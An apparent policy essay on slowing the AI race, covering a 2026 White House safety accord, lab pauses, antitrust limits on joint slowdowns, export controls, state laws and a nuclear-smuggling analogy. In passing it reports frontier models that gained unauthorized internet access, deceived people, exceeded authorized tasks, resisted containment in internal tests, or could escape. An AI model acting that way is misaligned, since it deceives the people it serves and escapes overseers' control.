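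The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was the product of that preference. Trump signed it that day with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
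- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and left open whether these measures should become law. The outside auditor resembles Amodei's evaluators, but the accord has no limits on the rate of progress like his, and no penalties. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

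Gan expects the accord not to slow the race because each lab can still choose how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable, and still gains as much from arriving early as it did before. Writing the four layers into law would make them binding, but would still let each lab choose its speed.

The audits could reduce risk by improving safety work, but racing labs would offset part of the benefit. If audits made safety research a quarter more productive, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario would fall from 75% to 63%, provided the labs kept their present speed. But because each step forward would be less dangerous, the labs would raise the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk would fall only to 66%. Across the larger improvements that Gan tests, faster racing offsets 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

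Only a common rule on research or complete openness slows the labs in this model. If every lab published each finding immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the extra danger that its own research created. Gan acknowledges that real publications are late and partial, and that foreign rivals can read them. Openness could weaken the race, but it would also give new suppliers what they need to serve customers whom the leading labs refuse.

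Gan doesn't try to measure how well the audits would work. They might also shorten the monitoring lag between rivals, an effect the model omits. But under the accord, each company's auditor reports to that company's board, and nobody has to publish the results, so a rival may learn nothing from the audits.

### What the labs did without an agreement

OpenAI's slowdown was the most visible. Axios reported on August 18 that for two weeks the company would pause some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November account of these changes, OpenAI says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a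 job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on September 28. The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

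Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, and at the end of November it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. In his second essay, Amodei outlined a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", although Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In June his company had wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause, but by November he was asking for a slower pace instead.

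These steps addressed problems that each lab could find in its own models. Neither lab had to agree on a common speed with anyone to take these steps.

### Did rivals fill the gap?

Frontier releases continued while OpenAI held back. Meta introduced its most capable models on October 12. The next day Google published its safety account of Gemini 4 Argon, and in November Anthropic had a new version of its strongest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Customers waiting for GPT-6.1 Astra had several alternatives, including OpenAI's existing models.

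These announcements show that substitutes were available, but they aren't good evidence that rivals sped up in response to OpenAI's restraint. Training and testing a frontier model takes months, so Meta had almost certainly planned its October release before OpenAI shelved anything. The same announcements would probably have appeared if OpenAI had kept to its schedule.

OpenAI withheld one model because of its faults, not because it objected to selling strong models in general. A rival that sold a better-behaved model would take the business without exposing customers to the same danger. But if the rival's model was just as deceptive and the rival's tests failed to reveal this, customers would still face that danger.

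The September pause lasted 11 days, so by itself it could have delayed the next level of capability by at most 11 days, and perhaps not at all if another lab was equally advanced or ahead. The pause could still have prevented an accident at OpenAI.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the industry's pace changed, because labs announce their releases but not how much compute they spend on research each week or how strong their unreleased models are. OpenAI may have used some of the idle computers for other work during its pause. A competitor may have sped up after hearing of the pause, or may have quietly paused too, and either decision might take months to affect a release.

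Axios reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. It said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

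Anthropic is right about internal use. Withholding a model keeps it from criminals and careless customers, but the model can still escape or help build its successor.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". An agreement in restraint of trade is a commitment, written or unwritten, between separate businesses that limits competition between them. Courts have long read the law as forbidding only unreasonable restraints, since almost any contract restrains somebody.

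Companies do not break this law merely by doing the same thing. If Alder slows down because its engineers are frightened, and Birch sees this and slows down too, each has made its own decision. But if Alder says it will slow down provided Birch does, and Birch promises to, they have an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that people who sue must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not merely that competitors acted alike.

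The line between the two can be hard to draw. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy among film distributors who had each received the same proposal, knew the others had received it, and then went along with it. A court could make a similar inference if a lab head publicly invited rivals to slow down and they publicly accepted and then slowed down.

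Once a court has found an agreement, it usually applies the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, so the court condemns them without hearing the justification. Alder and Birch could not defend an illegal limit on output by showing that it left their customers better off.

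### Applying the law to a pause

Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors not to develop or release products. A court that saw it as a limit on output could condemn it without asking whether it prevented a catastrophe. The legal risk depends on how the labs organize the pause. He illustrates this with a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the danger is under control.

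| Version of the scheme | What connects the labs | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself whether to pause | Public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Each lab hires the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Separate contracts with the auditor | Easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still holds back another lab's products |
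| The labs sign a pausing agreement | Promises to each other | High, and possibly illegal per se |

For a pause to work, labs need to tell each other when they stop, check that others have stopped, and punish anyone who cheats, but each of these also helps prosecutors prove that an agreement exists. The citric acid cartel needed monthly sales reports to check that its members were complying, and prosecutors look for such records as evidence.

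A joint pause might be unlawful even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had decided that competition is good for buyers. Labs would be making much the same argument if they defended a pause by saying that competition makes AI dangerous.

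One possible difference, according to Felstead, is that a catastrophe would fall mainly on people who never bought anything from the labs. This is a serious point, because bystanders can't refuse a rogue AI system the way a buyer can refuse to hire a cheap engineer. Still, a judge could reply that protecting bystanders is a job for Congress.

A lab's lawyers also have to consider what happens if a court finds a pause illegal. People who win a private antitrust case receive three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government has decided not to. An assurance from the White House would therefore not be enough to make a pause legally safe.

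The economics of pacing suggests a way around part of the problem. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two labs can hold back without promising each other anything, because each expects that speeding up would lead the other to race. American courts generally don't treat that kind of mutual expectation on its own as an agreement. If each lab independently invited evaluators in and published their findings, rivals could see one another's progress without exchanging secrets. But where racing and pacing could each last, the labs may need to talk to move from one to the other, and those conversations are legally risky.

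### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had made an illegal agreement to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) notes the potential harm to the companies' paying chatbot users. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) explains that the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on public statements by the companies' leaders. The complaint cites Amodei's statement that coordinating on the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one.

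Those two lines are probably less damaging than they sound together. If Altman meant that OpenAI would coordinate with its rivals regardless of the law, he gave the plaintiffs useful evidence. But Huamani and Chan report him as saying that the company didn't need legislation or an exemption before addressing AI safety, and someone who planned to act alone would also say that.

The subscribers face other difficulties. Leaders can agree with an essay without promising to follow it, and nobody had named a speed to slow down to. The leaders also addressed much of what they said to the government, and since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) competitors have generally been free to ask together for laws that would limit competition. The subscribers would also have to show that a slowdown happened and cost them something.

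There seems to have been no ruling by early December. Even if the case fails, it may make the labs' lawyers more cautious about letting executives discuss the pace of development with one another.

### The argument over an exemption

Amodei wanted a narrow waiver that would let labs discuss safety, while Altman thought OpenAI could act without one. They may have been talking about different things, since a lab doesn't need permission to delay its own model, but a joint limit on speed carries a serious legal risk, according to Felstead's analysis. On September 17, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had already tried to create an exemption.

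Officials and critics reacted badly. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two agencies that enforce federal antitrust law, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies were trying to protect themselves from newcomers. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption as broad. From another political direction, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

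The objection that a pause would shield the leading companies from new competitors is weak if those companies only pause, because newcomers could keep working and catch up. It is stronger if the same companies also write safety standards that only a rich lab can afford to meet. The signatories of the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to write standards, and Gan cites a law firm's warning that those meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

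Customers would have a better reason to object to a pause. If every leading lab stopped at once, each could spend less on developing new models without losing customers to the others, while subscribers kept paying for models that no longer improved. An ordinary cartel would benefit from the same arrangement, so an exemption would need to include a way to check whether a pause was producing safety work or only higher profits. Outside evaluators with access to the labs could help check this.

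In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked experts whether competition law should treat an agreement to slow down as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also thinks that existing law leaves labs more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

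That is probably true of sharing test methods or reporting incidents, but it is less reassuring for agreements to slow development. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act tells courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and standard-setting, and it protects groups from triple damages if they notify the government. The Act is meant to help companies do research together, and it generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict the research members do on their own. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center, is friendly to collaboration between AI companies, but the harms it thinks antitrust enforcers should look for include restricting output and suppressing innovation, and a joint slowdown could look like either.

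In February 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Felstead suggests that the agencies should say when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Such guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. He thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when a model reaches a defined level of danger, since obeying such a law is not a conspiracy. The law would also bind labs that had never wanted to join an agreement, but he considers it the least likely solution in the near term.

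### Europe's rules

Labs that sell in Europe must also obey Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so regulators can act against competitors who knowingly coordinate without making a firm promise. Its examples of prohibited agreements include those that limit or control "technical development", which describes a joint slowdown even more directly than American law does.

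In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The case shows that the Commission will punish competitors for slowing a technology even when they haven't fixed prices. The labs would say that their case is different because they were holding back a technology that endangers the public, whereas the carmakers held back one that would have protected it.

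European law allows a restrictive agreement if the companies can show that it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Labs could argue that safer AI is a better product, but if they failed to prove their case, an American exemption would not protect them.

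## Why agreements between governments can miss companies and local authorities

A law can require what competing labs can't safely promise each other, but when suppliers are in several countries, their governments have to agree on a treaty first. The treaty then reaches a company in steps: each government turns it into domestic law, an agency looks for violations and punishes them, and the company decides that obeying is better than risking the penalty.

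Suppose twenty countries agree to ban agents like the ones the freight company wants, and each has a 90% chance of making the ban work. If those chances are independent, there is an 88% chance that the ban fails in at least one country, and a buyer who can shop anywhere could buy the agents there.

### Where the chain breaks

The freight company could go to a lab in a country that never joined the treaty, or in one that passed the law but hired no inspectors. It could also ask a foreign subsidiary of Alder. A subsidiary is usually a separate company under the law of the place where it is registered, so a ban in Alder's home country may not cover it unless lawmakers wrote it to include foreign subsidiaries.

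Rented computing makes it even harder to say where AI development takes place, because the customer can be in one country, the cloud company in another and the chips in a third. American export law has traditionally treated shipping a chip abroad as an export, but not renting out time on a chip that is already there.

The hardest supplier for these agreements to reach is a private network in which each company does only part of the work. The best-documented network of this kind sold equipment for making nuclear weapons.

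### A. Q. Khan's network

In the early 1970s, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium company. Urenco used centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that concentrate the kind of uranium needed for reactor fuel or a bomb. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials.

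Pakistan used these suppliers to build its own enrichment plant. In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed, and he sold the surplus through many of the channels he had used for buying. The table combines Laufer's chronology with RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), and many of its dates are uncertain.

| Customer | Approximate dates | What the network supplied or offered |
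|---|---|---|
| Iran | Late 1980s to 1995 | Drawings and more than 2,000 centrifuge components and sub-assemblies |
| Iraq | 1990 | An offer of a bomb design and help with enrichment, which Iraq apparently declined because it suspected a trap |
| North Korea | About 1997 to 2003 | About two dozen centrifuges, with drawings and technical data |
| Libya | 1997 to 2003 | 20 assembled centrifuges, parts for 200 more, part of an order for 10,000, and blueprints for a bomb |

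Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges, more than Pakistan's surplus could supply. Each had about 100 parts, so Khan needed about a million, and he turned to ordinary businesses. His deputy, B. S. A. Tahir, signed a $13 million contract with Scomi Precision Engineering in Malaysia for 25,000 aluminum components. The company later said it had thought they were for Dubai's oil and gas industry. Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb* describes how a front company in Dubai, SMB Computers, sold the parts to Libya as "used machinery". The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* adds that the network's South African branch had prepared a system to run 1,000 centrifuges.

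Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, on how the network spread its work across countries. The design, factory, port and assembly could each be in a different country, and the customer in a fifth. Officials in any one country might see only a machine part.

Governments also passed up chances to stop Khan. By Laufer's account, American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so they could keep watching him. A Dutch court convicted him of espionage in 1983, but he won on appeal because he hadn't received a proper summons. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment plant, but then needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear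 weapons, and it exempted its defense programs from normal export controls. Malaysian police cleared Scomi and blamed European middlemen, according to Dawn.

Western intelligence agencies eventually got informants inside the network. On October 4, 2003, the ship BBC China made an unscheduled stop at Taranto, Italy, where American and Italian authorities removed five containers of centrifuge parts made at the Malaysian factory. Libya gave up its weapons program that December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him but kept him under house arrest. Spies and diplomats did most of this work, with very little help from export law. Even so, another container from the BBC China reached Libya in March 2004.

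Khan was a poor substitute for a lawful supplier. RUSI notes that much of Libya's equipment barely left its packing crates, partly because Libya lacked the expertise to use it, and that Khan had to replace some faulty goods. The equipment was also expensive. When the CIA told the Libyans that Khan had charged them $100 million, they answered that they had thought the price was $200 million. Libya could still buy after ordinary suppliers refused, but it ended up with an overpriced plant that it couldn't run.

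### What governments did about the trade

Nuclear exporters began trying in 1975 to stop buyers from shopping around. After India exploded a nuclear device made with material from a civilian program, seven countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They were nearly all the states that could then supply nuclear technology, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). The group now has 48 members.

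The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are meant to stop a buyer refused by one member from going to another. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* explains that when one member refuses an export, the others should not sell the same item or a similar one, and that members are supposed to report their refusals to each other. In 1992 the group added controls on goods with both civilian and nuclear uses, after discovering how many Iraq had bought. In 2004 it agreed that members could block any export they suspected was going to a weapons program, even if the item was not on a control list.

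The guidelines aren't binding, however. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* reports that Russia sent nuclear fuel to India in January 2001, although 32 of the 34 members had said this would contradict Russia's commitments. The group also had no authority over Malaysia or Dubai, since neither was a member. But Khan also had suppliers in Switzerland, Turkey, South Africa and South Korea, which were members by the time of the Libyan deal. A government can follow the guidelines and still not know what a small workshop in its own country is making.

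The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) went further because it binds every UN member, including those that had joined no group. Each state must pass and enforce laws that forbid private actors from making, acquiring or trading in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or financing such activity. It must also control exports, transit, re-export and brokering, which covers what Tahir's companies did in Dubai. The Acronym Institute notes that President Bush had already asked for such a resolution in September 2003, so the seizure at Taranto didn't prompt the idea.

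The resolution still depends on states passing their own laws. Each state chooses "appropriate" penalties, and a company in a state that never passes the law has broken no law there. The resolution's definition of a non-state actor also excludes anyone acting under a state's lawful authority. Khan said he had acted alone, but if his government had approved the sales, the ban on private trade would not have covered him. Chatham House points out that the duty to control materials at home isn't limited to private actors, so it covers some of what the definition leaves out.

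RUSI finds no network quite like Khan's in the two decades after the seizure. This may be partly because of the new rules, although Iran and North Korea kept buying parts illegally through their own networks.

### How AI differs

Khan had to ship heavy, distinctive objects by the thousand, so the authorities could seize them. Someone with a copy of an AI model can send it anywhere in hours, and once a developer has published a model's weights, there is no shipment left to intercept. Lack of skill, which hindered Libya, is also less of an obstacle for an AI buyer, because using a finished model takes much less expertise than running a centrifuge plant.

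Training a frontier model is easier to control than copying one because it takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, and data centers that use as much power as a city. But governments would have to decide what to look for inside those data centers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that AI can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles. Nearly all of the computing is also for lawful purposes, whereas few buyers have an innocent reason to want 10,000 uranium centrifuges.

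### When a buyer can get the chip elsewhere

American export law has its own version of the pay-someone-else problem, which it calls foreign availability. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires a process for judging whether a comparable foreign item is available in large enough quantities to make an American control ineffective. The Commerce Department's regulations divide this into four questions:

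- Does the item come from a source outside the United States?
- Can the country in question actually get it, either by importing it or by making it at home?
- Is its quality comparable?
- Is there enough of it to defeat the purpose of the control?

If the answer to all four is yes, the department can lift the control. In 1989 it did so for sales of a common class of desktop computer to the Soviet bloc, after concluding that other countries could supply similar machines. The president can still keep a control for national security reasons, but the regulations then call for negotiations with the other supplier's government to end the competing sales.

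The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its policy for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. A seller had to show that American customers would still have enough chips, submit the chips for independent testing in the United States, and send China no more than half the volume it shipped to American customers. More powerful chips remained under the presumption of denial. Supporters of sales argue that blocking them leaves the Chinese market to Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative.

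Huawei clearly meets the first two conditions. The evidence on quality is mixed. In December 2026, TechNode reported that DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. That shows the chips can serve customers, but doing so is less demanding than training a frontier model. Epoch AI's November analysis of Huawei's Horinger site found that its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

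The case for Huawei as a substitute supplier is weakest on quantity. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia sells millions. Huawei's production has grown since, but Epoch found in November 2026 that it still made far fewer chips than Nvidia. On this evidence, a Chinese company that needs chips for everyday use may find a substitute, but the country as a whole can't replace the chips that American controls keep out.

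The controls themselves could change the answer. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that they led Chinese firms to stockpile chips, rent computing through the cloud and speed up their own research. He cites DeepSeek, which trained a strong model on the H800, a restricted chip, and a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which the affected firms spent more on research and filed more patents. Higher spending doesn't necessarily mean the firms are catching up, though, and China wanted its own chips anyway. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for them. If Beijing will support Huawei whatever Washington does, selling more Nvidia chips adds to China's computing power without doing much to hold Huawei back.

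The test also measures only whether a control works, not how long it works for. If Huawei needs three years to produce enough good chips, the control has caused a three-year delay.

### State laws and the attempt to override them

Authorities within a country have the same problem on a smaller scale, and they can't set up customs checks at their borders. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

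New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version without that ban, closer to California's law.

Neither law would have made Alder or Birch turn down the freight company, because both laws mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The threshold may also miss important models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

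The federal government has tried to override state AI laws in the courts and in Congress. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a team to challenge them, objecting in its *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) memo to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". But an executive order can't cancel a state law, as Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* explains. In the slower route that JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes, the Commerce Department refers a law to the team, the Justice Department sues, and a court has to grant an injunction.

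In April the Justice Department moved to join a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. The law was the only state AI law that the president's order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argues that the law violates the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, an argument that has little bearing on a duty to report safety incidents. Manatt thinks a challenge to California's law would more likely rest on free speech.

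Only Congress could override the state laws all at once. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one attempt in June, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. The draft would also create federal requirements for frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI opposed the draft as written, but said a similar bill that overrode fewer state laws and gave federal agencies somewhat stronger powers would be an excellent first step.

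A strong federal rule would leave a lab no lax state to move to, while overriding state laws without a federal rule would remove whatever restraint those laws had provided. By early December Congress had passed neither. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

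### Competition for data centers

States and cities also compete for data centers. Virginia exempts them from sales tax on equipment, and in 2019 its legislature's audit commission estimated that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. A state that wanted to impose conditions on what happens inside a data center would have to worry about losing it to a neighboring state.

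A city's refusal may not stop a data center from being built. In August 2025 Tucson, Arizona, voted against annexing the land for a large data center called Project Blue. The developer continued with the same site outside the city limits, using a design that needed less water, so residents got only part of what they wanted.

Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House's plan for national AI rules would still let states use zoning to decide where AI infrastructure goes. It would bar them from regulating AI development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon". A county could refuse a data center because of its noise but not because of the model a lab planned to train there.

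### Do companies leave when the rules get stricter?

Some companies have moved their work to avoid a local rule. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company refused to get a permit. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. In March 2018, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe. Uber had gotten its California permit a year earlier, so the rule hadn't driven it out permanently, but in the meantime it had kept testing in Arizona under looser supervision.

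Computing can move between countries within months. In 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, which needs warehouses full of specialized computers. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that China's share of the world's mining fell from 44% to zero that summer, while America's rose from 17% in April to 35% in August. By September China's share was back to about a fifth, apparently because some miners had carried on in secret. A frontier data center is harder to move than a Bitcoin mine because it needs more power and better connections, but a lab can build its next one in a different country.

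Threats to leave are much more common than departures. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave, and it later opened offices there. Abiri quotes a warning from Anthropic that American developers might have to relocate overseas, but because of an energy shortage rather than regulation. In a survey he cites, 43% of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Their reasons included a lack of capital and skilled staff, so the survey figure doesn't show how many would leave because of regulation.

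Strict rules can also spread. A company that can't afford to lose a large market may follow that market's rules everywhere, because making one version of a product is cheaper than making several. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. American states also copy each other's rules. More than a dozen have adopted California's car emission standards, and New York rewrote its AI law to resemble California's.

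A rule's effect abroad depends on whether a company can vary its product by market. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation, and released them elsewhere. A company can easily follow a rule about how a chatbot treats customers in one country and ignore it in another. A rule about how a model is trained is harder to confine, because the company would have to train a second model to avoid following the rule everywhere. Rules on training should therefore spread more easily, provided the market that sets them is too valuable to abandon.

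### Mutually Assured Deregulation

Abiri challenges the claim that safety rules merely hand the lead to a rival country. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if a lead gained by deregulating lasts, rules slow companies down enough to matter, and getting ahead makes a country safer.

He thinks all of these are false. On one popular ranking, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. He argues that a country that gives up oversight for a lead of months accepts a permanent risk for a temporary benefit, and that it does not become safer if its rivals soon have the same dangerous abilities.

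Abiri points out that China regulates AI too. It requires security assessments before companies release chatbots to the public, which delayed Baidu's by about six months. China had also dropped a plan for blanket licensing to help its industry. Abiri cites Bradford's view that Europe lags in technology far more because of shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and restrictive immigration rules than because of digital regulation. He adds that clear procedures can save time. A British program that lets financial companies test products under supervision cut the time to authorization by 40%, and the median American drug review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process.

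These examples are good evidence that not every rule drives companies away. They are weaker evidence about a rule meant to slow development, because the British program and the drug reforms were designed to speed up approvals. A lab might stay in California if it had to write safety reports but leave if the state ordered it to stop training for a year. Regulators may also have picked the most promising companies for the British program, which could help explain why those companies raised 6.6 times as much investment as others.

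Abiri's point about short leads also supports the opposing view, because a short lead limits how long one country's halt can delay AI development. His argument is strongest for rules that make AI safer with little added burden, such as testing and incident reporting.

### What the United States, China and Britain had agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. After their September summit, Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but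 Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

None of it binds companies, because neither country has published terms that it could turn into law. Further agreement may be possible, since Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But Abiri notes that each power is wary of limits that might restrain it more than its rival, and an incident channel is easy to accept because it restrains neither.

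On November 30 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" among the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four principles: humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check developers' work; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

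The principles include no limit on speed and no penalties. Burnham has "asked" AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. G20 agreements are political promises, so even a signed compact would bind Google DeepMind in London only if Parliament passed a law, and OpenAI in San Francisco only if Congress or California did. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill.

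Burnham hopes to secure the compact during Britain's G20 presidency, which ends with a leaders' summit in November 2027, but he acknowledged that the world can't wait that long to act (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). If the leaders signed it at the summit and legislatures took another year to turn it into law, companies would not have to obey it until late 2028, two years after Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point".

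## Ways to leave no willing supplier

Even if every G20 country signed Burnham's compact, the freight company could still look for a supplier outside the G20. Other measures target substitute suppliers directly, and they differ in which suppliers they remove and whose agreement they need.

| Measure | Substitute it removes | Substitute it leaves | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | Developers that can't get enough chips for a new frontier model | Existing models, and countries that make their own chips | A few chip-making countries |
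| One rule for a whole market | Every supplier in that market | Suppliers abroad | One legislature |
| Conditional promises | The rivals that sign | The rivals that don't | Enough labs to reach the threshold |
| Payment to stop | Suppliers that take the money | Suppliers that appear later | The payers and each seller |
| A smaller prize | Mostly none, but rivals hurry less | Anyone who wants the customer's fee | The leading labs, or a government |
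| Liability and purchasing rules | Suppliers anywhere, for the buyers covered | Suppliers to all other buyers | The buyers' own government |

### Chips and the machines that make them

The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make most of the world's leading AI chips, including Nvidia's, and three companies supply nearly all the high-speed memory those chips need. These are chokepoints, inputs that few suppliers can provide and buyers can't quickly replace. If Birch can't get chips, it can't take over a frontier training run, however much a customer offers.

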